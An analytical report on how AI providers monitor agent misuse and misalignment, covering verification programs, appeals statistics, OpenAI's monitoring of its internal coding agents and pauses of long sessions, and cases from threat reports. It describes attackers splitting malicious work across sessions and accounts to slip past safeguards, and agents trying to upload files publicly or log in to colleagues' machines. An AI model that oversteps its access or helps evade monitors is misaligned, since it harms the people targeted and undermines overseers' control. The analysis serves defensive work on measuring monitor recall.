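ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeds 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the 34 out of 50 under Red Team Access. The highest two tiers therefore remove almost all of this obstacle for authorised testers. The test is much less informative about false alarms for defenders, because all the tasks were attacks and the 46 blocks under Defense Access were presumably intended. Measuring false alarms would require a set of legitimate defensive tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

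The safeguards blocked every unverified trial at the first prompt, so this did not test session monitoring either. An attacker who had divided the task carefully might have got further.

#### What verification can and cannot settle

In the GTG-1002 case, the attackers claimed to be security testers. Verification addresses this cover story by requiring evidence that is much harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the evidence the company now requires for Red Team Access. A small testing firm, for example, needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised qualifications, and proof of recent work.

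But a real tester can still attack a system without permission, and someone who steals a tester's account gets an agent with almost nothing to block it. Anthropic therefore requires security measures such as phishing-resistant logins, and it limits Red Team Access to 75 approved users per organisation. It also normally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can keep looking for misuse. Many participants are therefore monitored instead of interrupted, which raises the privacy objection again.

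Permission for a particular test is harder to verify than identity. Anthropic asks in-house teams to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but Anthropic can't easily check every approval itself. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to compare each tool call with the approved scope before it runs, and to pause unclear or high-risk changes until a person decides. The customer is probably better placed to do this check because it knows which servers it may test, but the check doesn't help if the customer is the attacker.

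Independent testers can't get Red Team Access because individuals can't apply for it. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) page says Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, and about places where somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

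How much verification reduces the total number of false alarms depends on how many of them come from people who would apply for it. Suppose that security professionals cause 80% of the 500 false flags left after the second stage, and that verification removes half of these. That leaves 300 false flags, and precision rises from 14% to 21%. The improvement is worthwhile, especially for verified users, but most flags are still wrong. The developer who was tidying up a user interface gains nothing, because they have no reason to apply for a security programme.

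### Appeals

People whom verification doesn't protect can appeal after they are banned. Between January and June 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans and overturned 42,000 of them. The table compares these figures with those for the second half of 2024, from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

| | July–December 2024 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts banned | 1.1 million | 11.4 million |
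| Appeals | 36,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 1,500 (4%) | 42,000 (11%) |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.14% | 0.37% |

The last row probably understates the share of bans that were mistakes, because only about 3% of banned users appealed, and some of the others may have been innocent people who didn't think it was worth the trouble. The 11% success rate of appeals could easily overstate that share, because innocent users have more reason to appeal than people running thousands of fake accounts. The figures also cover bans for every reason, including opening an account from an unsupported country, so they don't measure the error rate of agent monitors.

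The rise from 4% to 11% could mean that Anthropic made more mistakes, or that it became better at correcting them. The appeals alone can't show which, but in either case tens of thousands of people lost their accounts and got them back within half a year.

An appeal gives a reviewer some of the context that a monitor lacks, such as a contract for a security test. It also gives the company examples of false alarms that it can use to improve its monitor. But an appeal comes after the interruption, and the user has to do the work of appealing. Anthropic's help page on appeals says that replies are taking longer than normal. Delay matters most for temporary restrictions. For example, OpenAI invites API customers to contact support if they need access back before a seven-day period ends, and a reply after that would not help them.

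## What have companies reported from real agent traffic?

Snowflake's review is unusual because companies have published very few error rates from real agent traffic. OpenAI has described how it monitors the agents its own staff use, and AI companies have also published threat reports describing some of the people they have caught misusing their models.

### OpenAI's own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of misalignment, which here means an agent acting against the intentions of the people it works for. Most of the remaining 0.1% came from custom or local set-ups that the monitor didn't yet cover.

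The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time. It read everything the agent had seen and done, including the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. This gave it more evidence than Claude Code's monitor has, but also more text that could mislead it.

The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. An agent can do a lot in that time, so the system could find problems but usually not prevent them. For example, it found agents that had tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not yet found a real case of sabotage or of an agent secretly pursuing its own goals.

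A model might overlook misbehaviour by a copy of itself, so OpenAI runs several monitors over each trace, including older models. Using different models should help against misuse too, because an attacker's cover story that has convinced the agent may also convince a monitor built on the same model.

The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, and others that nobody had reported. The employees' reports are a useful check on recall because they did not depend on the monitor, but the strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. A monitor that catches all of 10 reported cases could still be missing about a quarter of such cases (at 95% confidence), while one that catches all of 300 is probably missing no more than 1%. Employees also report only what they notice, so the check is weak evidence of how well the monitor catches misbehaviour that is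 hard to see.

### Pausing a long session

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a monitor that can intervene while the agent is working. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model did unwanted things that the company's existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, rebuilt the safeguards, and then restored limited access.

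The old safeguards mostly judged single actions, by blocking forbidden ones and asking the user to approve sensitive ones. These checks fell short on runs that lasted hours or days because they judged each action separately. Per-request monitoring misses decomposition attacks for the same reason, although in these runs no person had planned the sequence of steps. A persistent agent also gets many chances to find gaps in the checks.

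The new monitor checks the trace as it grows for signs that the agent is bypassing a security boundary or a restriction set by the user. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can review the agent's actions and let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

To test the system, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It did not publish the number of replays, the share of bad actions caught, or a false-alarm rate. It described the first version as deliberately conservative and was still tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently common enough to matter.

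Even with those numbers, the test would be difficult to interpret. The agent did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour, and a replay in which it behaves well doesn't test whether the monitor would have caught the misbehaviour. The situations also came from the incidents that had led OpenAI to rebuild its safeguards, so the monitor probably did better on them than it would on new kinds of failure. OpenAI added that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That is encouraging, but OpenAI relies partly on the same monitor to detect circumvention.

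### What carries over to misuse

Both systems look for agents that overstep, but much of the method would also work for detecting misuse. Stopping the retailer's upload, for example, would require a monitor that can read the session as it happens and pause it. OpenAI's reports suggest that a company can run such monitors on real work, including sessions that last for days.

OpenAI's monitors check whether an agent has departed from what people wanted it to do. An agent that steals data for a thief is following its instructions, so its trace may contain no sign of disobedience. A misuse monitor would instead have to check whether the action harms somebody else and whether the user had permission, which was the difficult part of Snowflake's review.

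Asking the user also works much less well when that person is using a stolen password. They will tell the agent to continue, even when it is doing something strange that an honest employee would have every reason to stop and report.

A company could record the user's answer as evidence, but it would be weak. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers with no bad intentions approved about 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Even if attackers approve all such commands, they are only about 1.2 times as likely as honest users to approve one.

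The severity of a missed action also depends on who is directing the agent. In one miss that OpenAI judged to be low severity, the agent tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines while looking for a missing resource. If a stranger with a stolen password had been directing the agent, the same attempts could have been the start of an intrusion into the rest of the network.

OpenAI also has advantages with its own staff that it lacks with customers. It knows who its staff are and what they are working on, and it can read everything their agents do. Many business customers would not agree to this monitoring, so OpenAI developed Private Safety Processing. OpenAI can also reduce overreach by agents through training. For instance, its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer, though such training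 does not help when the user's instructions are the problem.

### How companies found the misuse

The companies' threat reports are the main sources of evidence about hostile users. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including break-ins, propaganda, surveillance and fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) is mostly about people using ChatGPT to write text rather than about agents. Many of the cases in both reports leave out how the company first noticed the activity, or attribute the discovery only to internal investigations. In the rest, the first sign was an automated flag, a link between accounts, or a tip from outside the company.

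One of the biology cases began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The platform had hidden the scientists' text by using a service with zero data retention. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's operator regained access within days. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

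In this case, the check on a single request worked but wasn't enough. The blocked request was most useful for finding the other accounts, so companies have good reason to keep records of failed attempts.

Anthropic used links between accounts to extend its investigation of a China-based operation that monitored dissidents. The operator had Claude process 15 to 30 or more news articles a day, score them for political sensitivity and write briefings for officials. Anthropic does not explain how it found the first accounts, but it used shared infrastructure to find a second group belonging to the same operator, and a wider network that it was still mapping.

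The strength of such a link depends on what the accounts share. In a related case, Anthropic found that two operations had used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides where a user's traffic comes from. Many unrelated customers may use the same exit point, so sharing one is much weaker evidence of a link than sharing a server that only the operator controls.

Anthropic first identified a propaganda network in the Central African Republic after a tip from INPACT and All Eyes on Wagner, groups that had been investigating a local radio station. The network's Russian-speaking operator used Claude to produce material for the station. AI companies also share leads with each other. A tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts in Kenya, and OpenAI began investigating an operation it calls "No Bell" after a lead from Meta.

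Outsiders can see evidence that the AI company lacks. Anthropic may see a propaganda campaign while somebody is still planning it, but it can't directly observe the campaign once the posts leave Claude. Meta sees the posts and the accounts that publish them. When a tip reveals a new operation, the company's own monitoring had not yet found it.

### Split work in real cases

The reports also confirm that attackers split their work, as researchers had predicted. An Iranian operator used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations to build malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the projects into ordinary web-development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions. This fits the experiments on decomposition, but Anthropic gives no success rate for the divided requests,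 so we can't tell how much the splitting helped.

A group in Yemen split up its work on guided weapons so that no single session revealed its purpose. It ran several copies of Claude at once: one wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why, so Anthropic must have banned at least some of the accounts only after the test. By then, the group had also built simulation software that worked without Claude.

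In another case, even complete sessions looked harmless. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and the exchanges didn't show the payments or that users thought they were talking to real people. A session monitor would have had very little evidence of misuse, but a monitor covering many accounts could at least have detected the scale. Most of the accounts belonged to networks that resell access to Claude, and Anthropic often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse.

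A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen API keys, the secret codes that programs use to access a model. The hacktivist's software switched between keys so that its requests blended in with those of the real owners. Each account's activity is then a mixture of two people's work, most of which may be innocent, and closing the account punishes its owner. However, a sudden change in the account's activity could reveal the theft, so the owner's earlier history would still be useful.

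### Why the cases give no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of misuse campaigns caught divided by the number that took place. The threat reports include only some of the campaigns caught and don't show how many took place. A company that describes 40 cases may have caught 40 out of 50 or 40 out of 4,000.

Larger counts have the same problem. In a separate analysis of cyber misuse, Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some and investigators found others. If next year's figure were twice as high, the cause could be better detection, more misuse, or attackers each opening more accounts.

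The published cases are also an unusual sample of the misuse that companies catch. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones. They probably leave out routine fraud that an automated check stopped in a minute, which makes the monitors look slower than they are. They also leave out attacks that nobody noticed, so they overstate how well the monitors work.

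This selection can mislead readers about attackers. Some of the people in these reports were careless. One scammer in OpenAI's report asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave "scammer" as their occupation. Members of three Iranian propaganda operations used VPNs to hide their location, then repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. Careless people are presumably easier to catch and identify, so we can't conclude from these reports that most attackers are careless.

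An absence of reported cases is also difficult to interpret. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, Anthropic found none of the reported misuse on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. There is some evidence that the stronger safeguards on those models may have deterred attackers, since one Chinese AI laboratory gave up trying to extract Fable's hacking skills and switched to models whose safeguards it considered weaker. But the report would also omit any misuse that the monitors missed.

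Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what its report calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. This is the closest the report comes to giving a total, and it is more informative than a list of notable cases because Anthropic started from a defined group and also counted the harmless projects. The count still depends on recognising which accounts belong to those institutions, many of which disguise their access.

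### What a provider could publish instead

A company can't estimate its recall well by checking a random sample of the sessions that its monitor passed, because harmful sessions are too rare. In the earlier example of a million sessions, the monitor missed 10 harmful ones and passed about 990,000 harmless ones. Someone who reviewed 10,000 passed sessions at random would have only about a 10% chance of finding any of the 10.

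Planted test campaigns are a much cheaper way to measure recall. The company would hire testers to misuse its agents through ordinary accounts, without telling the staff who run the monitors. The testers would target systems the company had set up for the purpose, so nobody else would be harmed. Because the company would know how many campaigns it had planted, it could count the ones it missed.

The results should be separate for each scope of monitoring, as in this invented example with 50 campaigns of each type.

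| Type of planted campaign | Caught before the harm | Caught afterwards | Never caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All in one session | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| Split over one account's sessions | 25 | 10 | 15 |
| Split over many accounts | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Combining these into an overall recall of 67% would hide that the company misses most campaigns that use many accounts. With 50 campaigns of each type, an estimate near 80% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is small enough to show such large differences.

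The table also shows timing more clearly than an average would. A campaign that the company never catches has no detection time, so an average leaves it out and makes the monitor look faster than it is. A monitor may have only a few hours to act. In one intrusion that Anthropic describes, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so detection within a day would have been too late to prevent it.

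To show how often its monitor raises false alarms, which planted campaigns would not measure, a company could publish how many flags the monitor raised on real traffic and what share its reviewers confirmed, as Snowflake did. It also needs to publish recall, because a monitor can reach a high confirmation rate by flagging only the most obvious cases.

Outside tips could provide a second estimate of recall. Suppose outsiders report 20 campaigns in a year, and the company's monitor had already flagged 12 of them. Its estimated recall is then

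12 / 20 = 60%

Threat reports can't be used for this calculation, because they usually leave out tips about accounts the company had already flagged. The method also assumes that outsiders are no more likely to notice the campaigns the monitor catches than the ones it misses. This is doubtful, since large and careless campaigns are easier for everyone to find. The estimate would therefore probably be too high.

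Planted campaigns have a similar weakness, because testers can include only the kinds of attack they think of. Companies may also worry that publishing the results would help attackers. Publishing totals every six months, without describing individual campaigns, would reduce that risk, though an attacker would still learn from the totals in the example to use many accounts.
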